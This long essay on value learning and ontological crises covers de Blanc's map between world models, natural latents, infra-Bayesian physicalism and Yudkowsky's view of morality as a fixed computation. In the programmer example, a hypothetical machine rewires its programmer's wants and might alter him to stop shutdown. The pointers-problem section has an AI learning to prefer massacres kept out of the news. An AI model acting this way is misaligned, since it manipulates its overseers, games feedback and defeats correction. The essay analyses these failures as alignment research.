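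Personal transformation raises a further problem, because the woman's values may change after she adopts. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that she weigh the utilities of her past, present and future selves together. She then has to decide how much weight to give each self, and her present and future selves may disagree about the weights.

Recent work treats discovering one's values as something an agent can plan for. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) extends the Jeffrey-Bolker theory to agents who refine their values, and proves a counterpart of the standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. If the woman could find out in advance how she would respond to parenthood, she would adopt in the first two cases and decline in the third. Her expected utility would be 0.5·10 + 0.3·4 + 0.2·4 = 7, compared with 4.6 if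 she has to choose now.

The paper also finds that when several people refine their values, a situation in which one person's gain is another's loss typically becomes one in which both can gain. For example, in an old story about negotiation, two people quarrel over an orange until they realise that one wants the juice and the other the peel.

An agent can most easily find out in advance what an unfamiliar outcome is like when a small sample is enough, as with tasting Vegemite. Looking after a nephew for a weekend gives only a rough idea of parenthood. A woman could learn the rest by adopting a child, but she could not then decide as if she hadn't adopted.

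## Carrying a utility function over to a new model of the world

When an agent's awareness grows, the agent keeps its old possibilities and adds to them or divides them. A larger change to its model of the world can remove the things its utility function takes as input. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function takes the motion of atoms as its input. The agent then adopts a quantum model. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent can now predict the future better, but it can't use its utility function to rank the futures it predicts.

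De Blanc calls it an ontological crisis when an agent comes to believe a new ontology in which its utility function is undefined. The agent can't make plans until it resolves the crisis. AIXI never faces one, because its utility depends on its percepts, and the set of possible percepts stays the same whatever it comes to believe. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects. Hibbard's agent, which looks for John Smith in whatever model it has learned, does face the problem.

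### A map between two models

De Blanc's solution keeps the old utility function and translates the states. Let φ be a map that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. A new state then gets the utility that the old function gave to its counterpart. Since exact counterparts may not exist, φ is stochastic, which means that it gives each new state s a probability distribution over old states. The new utility is an average:

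U₁(s) = Σ φ(o | s)·U₀(o), summed over the old states o

Choosing φ is the hard part. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models have identical structure, φ should pair up their states one to one, and if their structure is nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so.

He works with models that have finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the environment enters a state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on this state. Two kinds of matrix describe such a model:

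- For each action x, the transition matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state from each present state. (The x is a label, not a power.)
- The output matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one. The actions and readings are the same in both because they belong to the agent's body.

De Blanc also needs a map ψ from old states to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. He chooses φ and ψ so that each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of action x in the new model, we can translate the present state into the old model, apply the old matrix for x and translate the result back. This is ψT₀ˣφ, read from right to left, and it should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model's readings for the translated states, A₀φ, should also be close to the new model's readings,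 A₁. The same should hold in the other direction.

To measure closeness, de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It measures how badly a probability distribution Q predicts outcomes that actually follow another distribution P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i)·log₂[P(i)/Q(i)], summed over the outcomes i

The divergence is 0 if Q equals P. If P makes one outcome certain and Q gives that outcome a probability of q, the divergence is log₂(1/q), which is 1 when q is 1/2 and infinite when q is 0. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences between their columns. He then looks for the φ and ψ that minimise the total

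Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where both sums run over the actions x. The first two terms measure how well the old model simulates the new one, and the last two measure the reverse. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the second and fourth terms, which gives matrices of the wrong size. His text compares A₀φ with A₁, as here.)

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so its utility is 1 in cell 4 and 0 elsewhere. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

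A computer search found the map φ in the second column of this table. The last column adds an invented goal for comparison.

| New cell | Old cells it maps to | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 (0.503) or cell 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

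The agent should therefore walk to the right end of the longer corridor, as de Blanc thinks it should. The only other answer he finds at all plausible is new cell 4, one step short of the end, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. But if φ sent new cell 4 to old cell 4, the old model would predict the reading "right end" where the new model is certain the reading will be "neither", which would make the divergence infinite.

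The same kind of penalty explains why φ divides the middle cell, new cell 3, almost equally. Suppose φ sent it entirely to old cell 2. A step left from there leads to old cell 1, which the map back, ψ, sends to new cell 1. But in the new model, a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2. The simulation would give the correct result a probability of 0, so the penalty would again be infinite. With the divided φ, the simulated step ends in old cell 2 with probability 0.496, and ψ sends old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715. The correct result then has a probability of 0.496 × 0.715, or about 0.35, and the penalty is only about 1.5.

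De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is fair when we start from the old model, whose two middle cells return to themselves with probabilities 0.851 and 0.856. But when we start from the new model, the middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to end up as cell 2 or cell 4.

### Problems with the method

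De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a starting point for work on the subject. It applies only to finite models and takes too much computation to be practical for large ones. Even for the corridor, his search found several local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and the maps above are the best result of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a worse optimum could end up with a different utility function because of where its search began. De Blanc also leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when states vary continuously.

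*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, contains two objections. One reader thought that changing ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that any search for a specific algorithm was "doomed or at least highly premature". Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric (D(P ‖ Q) usually differs from D(Q ‖ P)). This asymmetry matters less here because the total includes simulations in both directions, so it stays the same if we exchange the two models together with φ and ψ. But other measures of distance would also give a symmetric total, and de Blanc gives no argument for preferring this one.

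A good map can also lose something the agent would care about. Suppose the agent wants to get as far as possible along a line with ten positions, then discovers that each position consists of ten smaller ones. If φ sends each group of ten to its old position, all ten get the same utility, and the agent has no reason to move within a group. It might well prefer a utility that rises smoothly over all hundred positions. De Blanc's criterion scores maps only by how well they predict, so this preference doesn't affect the score.

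### A diamond maximiser without atoms

*Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same problem, describes what can happen if nobody translates the utility function. Its example is an agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics, so every hypothesis the agent can consider describes a universe of classical atoms.

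When the agent finds evidence of quantum physics, none of its hypotheses describes the real universe directly. The simplest one that fits probably describes a gigantic computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates a quantum universe and sends the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to make diamonds in the world outside this imaginary computer, and its behavior would be hard to predict.

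Adding quantum hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function finds no carbon atoms in them and returns the same number c every time. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that the world is quantum. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = 0.999999·c + 0.000001·V(a)

where V(a) is the amount of diamond the agent expects from the action if the world is classical after all. The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the agent's choice. It behaves exactly as if it were certain that the world is made of classical atoms.

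We might expect a sensible agent to redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. But then it has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than the most common kind of carbon, belongs in a real diamond. The tutorial compares this with how people should value chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and rocks can easily tell people from things. Once she learns that minds have parts, she can ask how much to care about a chimpanzee, which has some of those parts but can't use complex language. She may need all her moral views to answer, and she can't settle the question by measuring predictive accuracy. An artificial agent could ask its programmers about such cases, unless it can no longer identify them in its new model.

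### Rescuing the utility function

In the Arbital article *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X.

In the article's example, people value warmth in the world for its own sake. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. When these people picture moving particles, they feel nothing, and some conclude that the universe contains no real heat and nothing worth caring about. Under the rule, the moving particles are heat, so they keep the value that heat had before, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter. Anyone whose emotions don't adjust should make a habit of picturing warmth whenever she pictures the particles. A useful test is to ask what you would value if you had grown up knowing what heat is and nobody had suggested that it should upset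 you.

Arbital argues that "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a statement of physics but includes the value judgement that only the basic components of the universe can matter. We had no reason to expect those components to match the concepts we were born with. Consistency alone doesn't favour the rule, because an agent that has stopped caring about warmth and one that values moving particles are both consistent. The article addresses people who are still undecided, and appeals to their sense that a utility function of zero everywhere would be a bad way to resolve the confusion.

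The rule specifies what a good translation should achieve but not how to find one. For heat, we know Y from physics. If people had valued the heat of fires and the heat of chilli peppers as a single thing, they would discover two unrelated processes and have to decide whether to give both the old value. An artificial agent would also need a procedure for finding Y in a model it had learned itself.

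### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth explains why such a procedure is hard to define. He starts from the premise that people mostly value latent variables, which are quantities they infer and don't observe directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in our models of the world.

Suppose a woman hopes that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is happy. Her utility is world-determined, since it depends on whether he is happy and not on whether she finds out. But it also depends on a variable in her model, and the model may contain things that don't exist. If she also wants ghosts to be happy, it isn't clear what it would mean for the world to satisfy that wish.

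If an AI with a more accurate model tries to help her by using her model, it will make her mistakes. But its own model may not contain the variables that her utility function takes as inputs.

Asking her doesn't avoid the dilemma. Suppose the AI shows her pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She would rank a world with a massacre low if she knew about it, but she will notice the massacre only if it appears in the pictures, for example in a news report. The AI may then learn to prefer massacres that stay out of the news. Watching what she does isn't enough either, because her actions depend on her estimates. The AI also can't learn from her actions how much she values people she can't affect.

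*The Pointers Problem* requires a solution to tell us when a variable in one model corresponds to something in another model or in the world, and what it corresponds to. The paper doesn't offer such a solution. Wentworth is confident that some concepts do correspond to something. Anyone who examines one tree learns about other trees, and even an alien with a very different model could discover this pattern.

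### When two models must share a variable

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when such a correspondence must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have learned different models of the same environment. Alice wants to be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers. She doesn't know what variable Bob uses. The theorem has three conditions:

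- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other things.
- Mediation: in each model, the latent variable screens off X₁ from X₂, which makes them independent given its value.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to work out Alice's latent variable, and so is X₂ alone.

When the first two conditions hold, Alice has her guarantee if and only if the third holds. Wentworth and Lorell use the term "natural latent" for a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy.

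One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either X₁ or X₂, and once we know the temperature, learning one gives us almost no information about the other.

To see why Bob's model must contain the temperature, suppose that the gas is either hot or cold and that each chunk shows which. Let p be the probability that the gas is hot, given some value of Bob's variable. By mediation, the two chunks are independent given this value, so the probability that one is hot and the other cold is 2p(1 − p). But the chunks always match, so this probability must be 0, and p must be 0 or 1. Bob's variable therefore determines the temperature, even if he has no word for temperature.

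Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. X₁ works because once we know it, learning it again tells us nothing more about X₂, and X₂ works for the same reason. If Alice's variable is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

We can apply this to an ontological crisis by treating the old model as Alice's and the new model as Bob's. De Blanc's agent values a certain temperature. If its quantum model makes the same predictions about the two chunks and fully explains the connection between them, then temperature is some function f(z) of the quantum model's variables z. The agent can use U(f(z)) as its new utility function without needing to find any atoms. The function f serves the same purpose as de Blanc's φ, but doesn't require averaging over several old states.

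The result also holds approximately. In another example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. Someone who knows the second batch has an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The batches are related only through the coin's bias, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most twice this uncertainty, or about 0.12 bits, about the first majority.

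But a natural latent doesn't always exist. Suppose the rain reports from two weather stations agree 90% of the time, and every combination of reports sometimes occurs. Neither report determines anything about the other, so only a constant satisfies redundancy exactly, and a constant can't explain why the reports usually agree. The agreement condition also limits the guarantee. Agents often change their models because the old one made bad predictions, and the guarantee covers only the parts of the world that the old model predicted correctly.

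The theorem also doesn't give the agents a way to find the matching variables. Wentworth and Lorell describe finding them as hard work that remains to be done. People may also value things that are not natural latents. For example, they may care about a stranger's last thought. If that thought left no trace in any two separate parts of the world, a new model could make all the same predictions without including it.

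### One domain for all physical theories

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel avoid most of this translation by defining an agent's preferences over which computations the universe runs and what they output, a domain that discoveries in physics don't change. The agent's hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms, such as atoms in one and quantum states in another. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform converts each hypothesis into beliefs about which computations the universe runs, and the agent evaluates those.

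*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) explains what it means for the universe to run a computation. We first list every answer the computation could conceivably have, including wrong ones, such as 16 or 42 for 7 × 9. We then ask which are consistent with a given physical history. If somebody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, or arranged 63 objects in seven rows of nine, only 63 is consistent with what happened. If nothing in the history depends on the answer, the universe hasn't run the computation.

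The same test applies to the enormous computation a person's brain carries out. On this view, a woman who wants her friend to be happy wants the universe to run certain computations, and it doesn't matter to her whether brains turn out to be made of atoms or quantum fields. The utility functions of all agents of this kind have the same domain, so we can say exactly what it means for two agents to have the same utility function. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to quantum mechanics, the physics that caused the crisis in de Blanc's example.

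The theory is infra-Bayesian because the agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and picks the action whose expected result is best in the worst case. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy says that she and her colleagues developed this approach for agents that can't assume their hypotheses include the true environment. An agent that is part of the universe can never assume this, because it can't contain a complete description of something larger than itself.

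One drawback is that the agent can only value facts about which computations the universe runs. If someone values diamonds, or, like Oscar, wants water itself and not something that behaves like it, it isn't obvious which computations she wants the universe to run. In the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy says that the theory includes ways to translate other ontologies into this one, so an agent with values like these still needs a translation.

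The other cost is the monotonicity principle, according to which running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates it with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. In terms of utility, the principle requires

u(neither) ≤ u(red) ≤ u(both)

u(neither) ≤ u(green) ≤ u(both)

The agent may prefer red to green or green to red, but it can't prefer having no experience to being in the red room. More generally, the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and for a selfish agent so is its own death. Many people, however, think that some lives are so full of suffering that it would be better not to live them. Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to her theory, and says that every solution she knows requires accepting something philosophically strange.

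The principle comes from combining the bridge transform with worst-case reasoning. The original transform never rules out the possibility that the universe runs every computation. Suppose an agent wants the universe not to run a computation that amounts to torture. Whatever the agent does, its worst case includes the torture, so no action looks better than any other in that respect. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a new transform that starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. An agent that uses it can prefer that the universe not run a particular computation. The new transform removes the second drawback but not the first.

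### Concepts that match nothing

Some concepts in the old model have no counterpart in the new one. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of someone who wants to find his sister and then learns that he never had one. He also describes a devout Christian who loses her faith. She may keep some of her goals, such as helping the poor, and find new reasons for them. Pärnpuu argues that ontological crises are several different problems that need different solutions. Replacing atoms with smaller particles changes how detailed a model is, whereas the goal of finding a sister turns out to be unfounded.

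The proposals differ on what should happen in such cases. Suppose a woman values the existence of souls for its own sake and believes that souls survive death. In her old model, her neighbour is either alive with a soul or dead with a surviving soul, and she assigns each state a utility of 1. She then stops believing in souls, so in her new model the neighbour is only alive or dead.

| Method | Neighbour alive | Neighbour dead |
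|---|---|---|
| Her old utility function | 1 | 1 |
| De Blanc's map | 1 | 1 |
| Zero wherever there are no souls | 0 | 0 |
| Returning to the feeling behind the belief | 1 | 0 |

The two models make the same predictions about everything she could do or observe, so de Blanc's method pairs their states perfectly. This part of her utility function therefore still assigns no loss to her neighbour's death, although her only reason for that was a belief she has given up. If the function instead returns 0 when there are no souls, his death again makes no difference. And if she still thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that souls exist, this part of her utility function will affect her choices only through what would happen if they do, as with the diamond maximiser.

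The theorem about natural latents gives a partial answer. The soul was partly meant to explain why the neighbour is recognisably the same person on Monday and on Friday. If his behaviour on either day alone is enough to reveal what stays the same, then that is roughly a natural latent, and any model that explains the connection between the two days must include it, perhaps as his character. The claim that his soul would outlive his body predicted nothing she could observe, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that anything in the new model corresponds to it.

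The last row of the table follows a suggestion in Arbital's article for handling explicit theories that grew out of a factual mistake. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth valuable can go back to her original feelings about warmth and apply them to what heat really is, rather than look for the most similar thing that exists, such as electricity. In the same way, the woman might realise that she valued her neighbour's soul because she was attached to him, and conclude that she wants him to stay alive.

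People can't always undo a mistake so neatly, because good ideas may depend on it. Arbital notes that the belief that all people have equal rights developed partly from the belief that God created their souls equal. We might lose this idea if we gave up every moral theory with a mistaken belief in its history, but if we kept every theory that we could somehow fit to the new facts, we might preserve many that are incoherent or cruel. Arbital leaves open which theories to keep, and two people with the same old utility function could choose differently and end up with different new ones.

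## Moral preference as a fixed computation

The woman who no longer believes in souls has to decide what she really cared about, and she might decide wrongly. She can be wrong only if something other than her decision determines her moral preference. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that "right" stands for a particular question. A person's brain works on this question whenever she wonders what she should do, and the answer doesn't depend on what she concludes. He came to this view by thinking about a machine whose aim was to do what somebody wanted.

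### Doing what the programmer wants

In Yudkowsky's example, a programmer builds a very powerful machine to do what he wants. At first he has a weak desire for X, which is hard to obtain. Y is easy to make and keep, and Yudkowsky suggests iron atoms because they are highly stable. The third column of the table gives the utilities in his example, and the last column gives an alternative that some of his readers preferred.

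| What the programmer wants in the end | What exists | Utility by his wants in the end | Utility by his wants at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, weakly | 20 units of X | 20 | 20 |
| Y, strongly | 20 units of X | 0 | 20 |
| X, weakly | 30 units of Y | 0 | 0 |
| Y, strongly | 30 units of Y | 60 | 0 |

With the utilities in the third column, the machine gets 20 by making X. It gets 60 by altering the programmer to strongly want Y and then making Y. If it has a 50% chance of making X and a 99% chance of carrying out the other plan, the two plans have expected utilities of 10 and 59.4. The machine therefore alters the programmer and fills the world with iron.

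The problem with this machine is the domain of its utility function. Each outcome includes what the programmer wants in that outcome, so the machine can change his wants as it can any other part of the outcome. It can do this without a delusion box and with a perfectly accurate model of the world.

Yudkowsky considers several repairs and rejects them all. Limiting the utility function, or making it ignore how strongly the programmer wants things, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a satisfied want counts as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0. If the machine can supply X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.999, it still does better by making the programmer want Y instead of X. If the designers forbid the machine to change the programmer at all, it can never speak to him, because talking to someone changes him. If they forbid only certain methods, such as drugs and surgery, the machine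 has a reason to look for others, and a machine much cleverer than the designers would probably find one.

In the discussion under *Morality as Fixed Computation*, several readers proposed what they thought was an easy repair. One suggested that the machine should treat the programmer's desires as constant when it compares plans, and others that it should serve the wants he had before it started running. The last column of the table shows this approach. The machine no longer gains utility merely from altering him, although it might still do so for another reason, such as to stop him from switching it off.

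This repair changes what the utility function depends on, as did Hibbard's proposal to judge outcomes by the values people had before the agent could influence them. But it holds the wrong thing fixed. Suppose X is a drug, and the programmer wants it only because he thinks it will cure his daughter. If he later learns that it would poison her, the function in the last column still assigns 20 to a world with 20 units of the drug. A better function would hold fixed whatever explains both why he wanted the drug and why he would stop wanting it.

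Yudkowsky also points out that people don't evaluate their own futures as this machine does. If we approved of every future in which we want something and get it, we would ask someone to make us want something easy to get. One reader objected that people sometimes do this, since ascetics train themselves to live simply, and few of us would refuse a pill that made vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. Another reader answered that these people change only what they want as a means to something else, not what they want for its own sake. That fits the juice drinker, who wants pleasure and health before and after the pill. It may not fit every ascetic, and the reader who suggested it admitted that it would be very difficult to test.

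### The two calculators

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, the first works out the answer to "What is 2 + 3?" The second works out the answer to "What does this calculator display when someone presses 2, + and 3?"

If a faulty circuit makes the first calculator display 6, its answer is wrong, because the correct answer n must satisfy n = 2 + 3, and only 5 does. The second calculator can't give a wrong answer, because its answer only has to equal the number it displays. That condition is n = n, which every number satisfies.

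The programmer's machine resembles the second calculator, because whatever it makes him want becomes the correct thing to provide. Yudkowsky thinks that people resemble the first. A woman who wonders what she should do is asking something like "What will save my friends, and my people, from getting hurt?", together with many other questions about fun, jokes and control over one's own life. When she says she should do X, she means that X answers this long question. If she were instead trying to predict her own decision, every decision would be right as soon as she made it.

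She can't write the question out because her brain works on it without giving her access to its full wording, and Yudkowsky thinks no short version comes close. She can therefore misdescribe the question as well as misjudge what would save her friends. A philosopher misdescribes it when she claims that only pleasure matters, then refuses to enter an experience machine and can't explain why.

The second kind of mistake makes it hard to hand the question over to a machine. Yudkowsky imagines a calculator of the first kind that can design another machine but can't inspect its own circuits. It can't tell the new machine which question to answer, so the machine would have to find the question in the calculator's circuits. The short cut of assigning utility 1 whenever the calculator asks something and the machine answers it has the same fault as the programmer's utility function, since the machine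 could rewire the calculator to ask something easy. Yudkowsky did not offer a solution in the essay and wrote that he was still working on parts of the problem.

He later restated the view in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* with the example of six apples on a table. Six is the result of applying a function, counting, to what is on the table, and isn't written on any of the apples. There are still six apples if someone miscounts them, if nobody is looking, or if a pill makes you see seven. Yudkowsky thinks "right" names a function of this kind, though a far more complicated one. He argues that we can be confused about ethics and still be sure that making paperclips isn't all that matters, just as someone confused about the nature of numbers can be sure that the number of apples isn't a paperclip.

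### How values can change while the question stays fixed

People change their moral views when they hear good arguments, and Yudkowsky wants to allow for this. The philosopher Toby Ord pressed him on how, using the example of Mary, who at present values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value everyone's pleasure equally, and no other argument would lead her to value anything else. Ord asked whether Mary's question is "What maximises Mary's pleasure?" or "What maximises the sum of pleasure?"

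Yudkowsky answered that Mary's question includes both her present aim and the way she responds to arguments. He distinguishes this starting state from the result of letting it develop according to its own rules, and he takes "should" to refer to the result. On his view, Mary should therefore maximise everyone's pleasure even if she never hears the arguments. Similarly, a short computer program determines its output from the start, though nobody may know the output until someone runs it.

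Arguments may even change what Mary accepts as an argument. All such changes still belong to the same question if they follow from Q. Arbital lists three kinds of development that count:

- More knowledge. If a friend asks for orange juice and you find only lemonade in her refrigerator, you may bring the lemonade, because she would want it if she knew what you know.
- More arguments. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might change his mind after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation.
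- More self-knowledge. A man who thinks he wants to ban green shoes out of goodness might give up the idea if he could see how much bitterness he feels towards the people who wear them.

On Yudkowsky's account, taking a pill that made you think it right to murder children would not make the murders right. The answer to the moral question you ask now would stay the same, but you would become someone who acts on the answer to a different question.

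Ord then asked whether two good changes in values can add up to a bad one. In this case, a person with one set of values approves of adopting a second set, and after adopting it approves of a third, but would not have approved of the third at the start. Yudkowsky called this progress, and added that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. His answer fits his account, because the third set can follow from Q even if the person would at first have recoiled from it.

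### Ord's summary and ideal advisors

Ord had summarised Yudkowsky's view as the claim that "I should do X" means that I would attempt X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky rejected this summary, and Ord thought the position it described was false. Yet the summary gives the same result for Mary, who would try to maximise everyone's pleasure if she had all the relevant information and arguments.

One remaining difference concerns which arguments are relevant. Yudkowsky pointed out that calling an argument "relevant" already separates influences we approve of from influences we don't, and he considered this separation part of the moral question. He also doubted that there is only one way to be fully informed, because hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead a person to different values. For example, a woman might hear one argument that animal suffering matters as much as human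 suffering and another that only beings who can make promises have moral claims. The one she hears first might convince her and lead her to dismiss the other.

Taken literally, the summary also leads to bad advice. Someone with an unexplained pain should see a doctor, but if he were fully informed, he would already know the cause and might not bother. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by asking what a person's fully informed self would want for him as he actually is. His example is Lonnie, a homesick traveller who craves milk but doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Philosophers call such theories ideal-advisor theories.

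Defining a value as what someone would do under certain conditions has a related problem, because creating those conditions may change the person. Philosophers have found the same fault in simple definitions of physical dispositions. A dead wire might be attached to a device that makes it live as soon as anything touches it. The wire would shock you if you touched it, but it isn't live now. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* reports that most philosophers believe counterexamples by C. B. Martin, Alexander Bird and others refute these definitions. Similarly, learning every detail of his brother's death might unhinge a man and make him want to kill, but it wouldn't follow that he should kill now.

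Lonnie's advisor is concerned only with what is good for Lonnie. For morality, *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* gives a formula in Railton's style, in which a rational, fully informed agent asks how to produce the most non-moral goodness while counting everybody's interests equally. Under the ideal-observer theory Roderick Firth proposed in 1952, an act is right if an observer who knew all the non-moral facts, vividly imagined them and had no personal stake would approve of it. Both theories make impartiality part of the definition, whereas in Yudkowsky's theory the person's own question determines how impartial she should be.

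Michael Smith had another reason to define values by what people would want. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he begins with three claims that seem plausible separately but hard to combine:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs.
2. Someone who judges an act right necessarily has some motive to do it.
3. Motives require desires, and no belief about the world guarantees a desire.

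Smith wants to keep all three claims. If believing that an act is right amounts to believing that one would favour it under suitable conditions, then a person who believes this but has no desire to do it is failing by her own standards. Depression or exhaustion can cause such a failure, so he limits the second claim to rational people. Railton rejects the second claim and explains the usual link between moral belief and motive by how we raise children.

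Yudkowsky also rejects it. A machine that wants only paperclips could work out exactly what is right and still make paperclips, without any error in its reasoning. Smith discusses a similar example from Philippa Foot, in which a person knows that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person, but doesn't care.

David Lewis's paper in the symposium, also called *Dispositional theories of value*, covers values in general. It roughly defines our values as exactly what we would be disposed to value in ideal conditions. This definition has two readings. Suppose a pill in the water supply made everybody disposed to value cruelty, even under ideal conditions. If "disposed" means disposed at the time being described, cruelty would become a value. If it means disposed as we actually are now, cruelty would remain bad, and the people who drank the water would no longer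 value what is valuable. Philosophers call the second reading rigid because it keeps using our actual dispositions when we describe imaginary situations, just as "water" still refers to H₂O when we describe a planet with XYZ in its lakes.

Yudkowsky's view resembles the rigid reading. According to Arbital, "right" refers to a fixed result for each person at each moment, which we could in principle work out from her actual brain. But he doesn't think moral claims are about brains. When Mary calls an act wrong because it would hurt someone, she is talking about the victim, though her brain explains why she considers victims.

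We could also read Ord's summary rigidly, so that an imaginary pill makes no difference to what anyone should do. On that reading, much of his dispute with Yudkowsky is about which changes count as becoming informed, and a one-line definition can't settle that.

### Which computation a brain carries out

All this assumes that a brain carries out one computation in particular. A famous puzzle in Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) casts doubt on that. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. A sceptic claims that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

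x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5 otherwise

If he is right, you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums fit both functions, so what makes it true that you meant plus?

Kripke raises two objections to the reply that you were always disposed to answer 125. First, people are also disposed to make mistakes. If you regularly forget to carry a digit in long sums, your dispositions perfectly fit some odd function, so something other than your dispositions has to determine that you are doing addition badly. Second, you have no dispositions for numbers too long to read in a lifetime, but addition is still defined for them.

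The calculators don't raise this problem in practice, because people made them for a purpose. We call a calculator faulty when it displays 6 for 2 + 3 because we know it was meant to add. Nobody made Mary's brain to answer a moral question. Suppose she cares less about strangers when she is tired. The physical facts about her brain fit two descriptions: she is working on an impartial question and tiredness makes her err, or she is working on a question in which strangers count for less when she is tired.

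A common answer to Kripke is that addition is a much simpler and more natural function than quus, and so a better interpretation of what you do. This helps less with "right", because Yudkowsky thinks the moral question has no simple form. If Mary regrets her evening judgements every morning but never regrets her morning judgements in the evening, that is a reason to count the evening ones as mistakes. But her brain also produces these regrets, and a sceptic can ask why we should treat her morning judgements as the correct ones.

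Yudkowsky accepts that Q doesn't determine a result until someone chooses how to extrapolate it, and he regards this choice as a moral judgement too. But he insists that the choice must come from Q, because defining E(Q) as whatever E(Q) approves would either never produce an answer or allow any answer, as with the second calculator. For machines, he suggested trying all the ways of extrapolating Q and seeing how far the results agree.

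That suggestion also points to a more modest version of the view. If every reasonable interpretation of Mary's brain implies that torturing people for fun is wrong, then that is the answer to her moral question, and she could be mistaken about it. If the interpretations differ on how much she owes to strangers, her question may have no definite answer there. On this version, some moral questions will not have the fixed answers that Yudkowsky's title implies.

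### Whether people with different questions can disagree

Two people's brains might carry out definite but different computations. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons considered a case like this in the early 1990s, with a planet they called Moral Twin Earth, which is like Earth except that its people respond differently to moral matters. Suppose that the consequences of acts ultimately govern how people on Earth use the word "right". On Moral Twin Earth, rules about duties govern its use instead, perhaps because people there feel guilt more easily and sympathy less.

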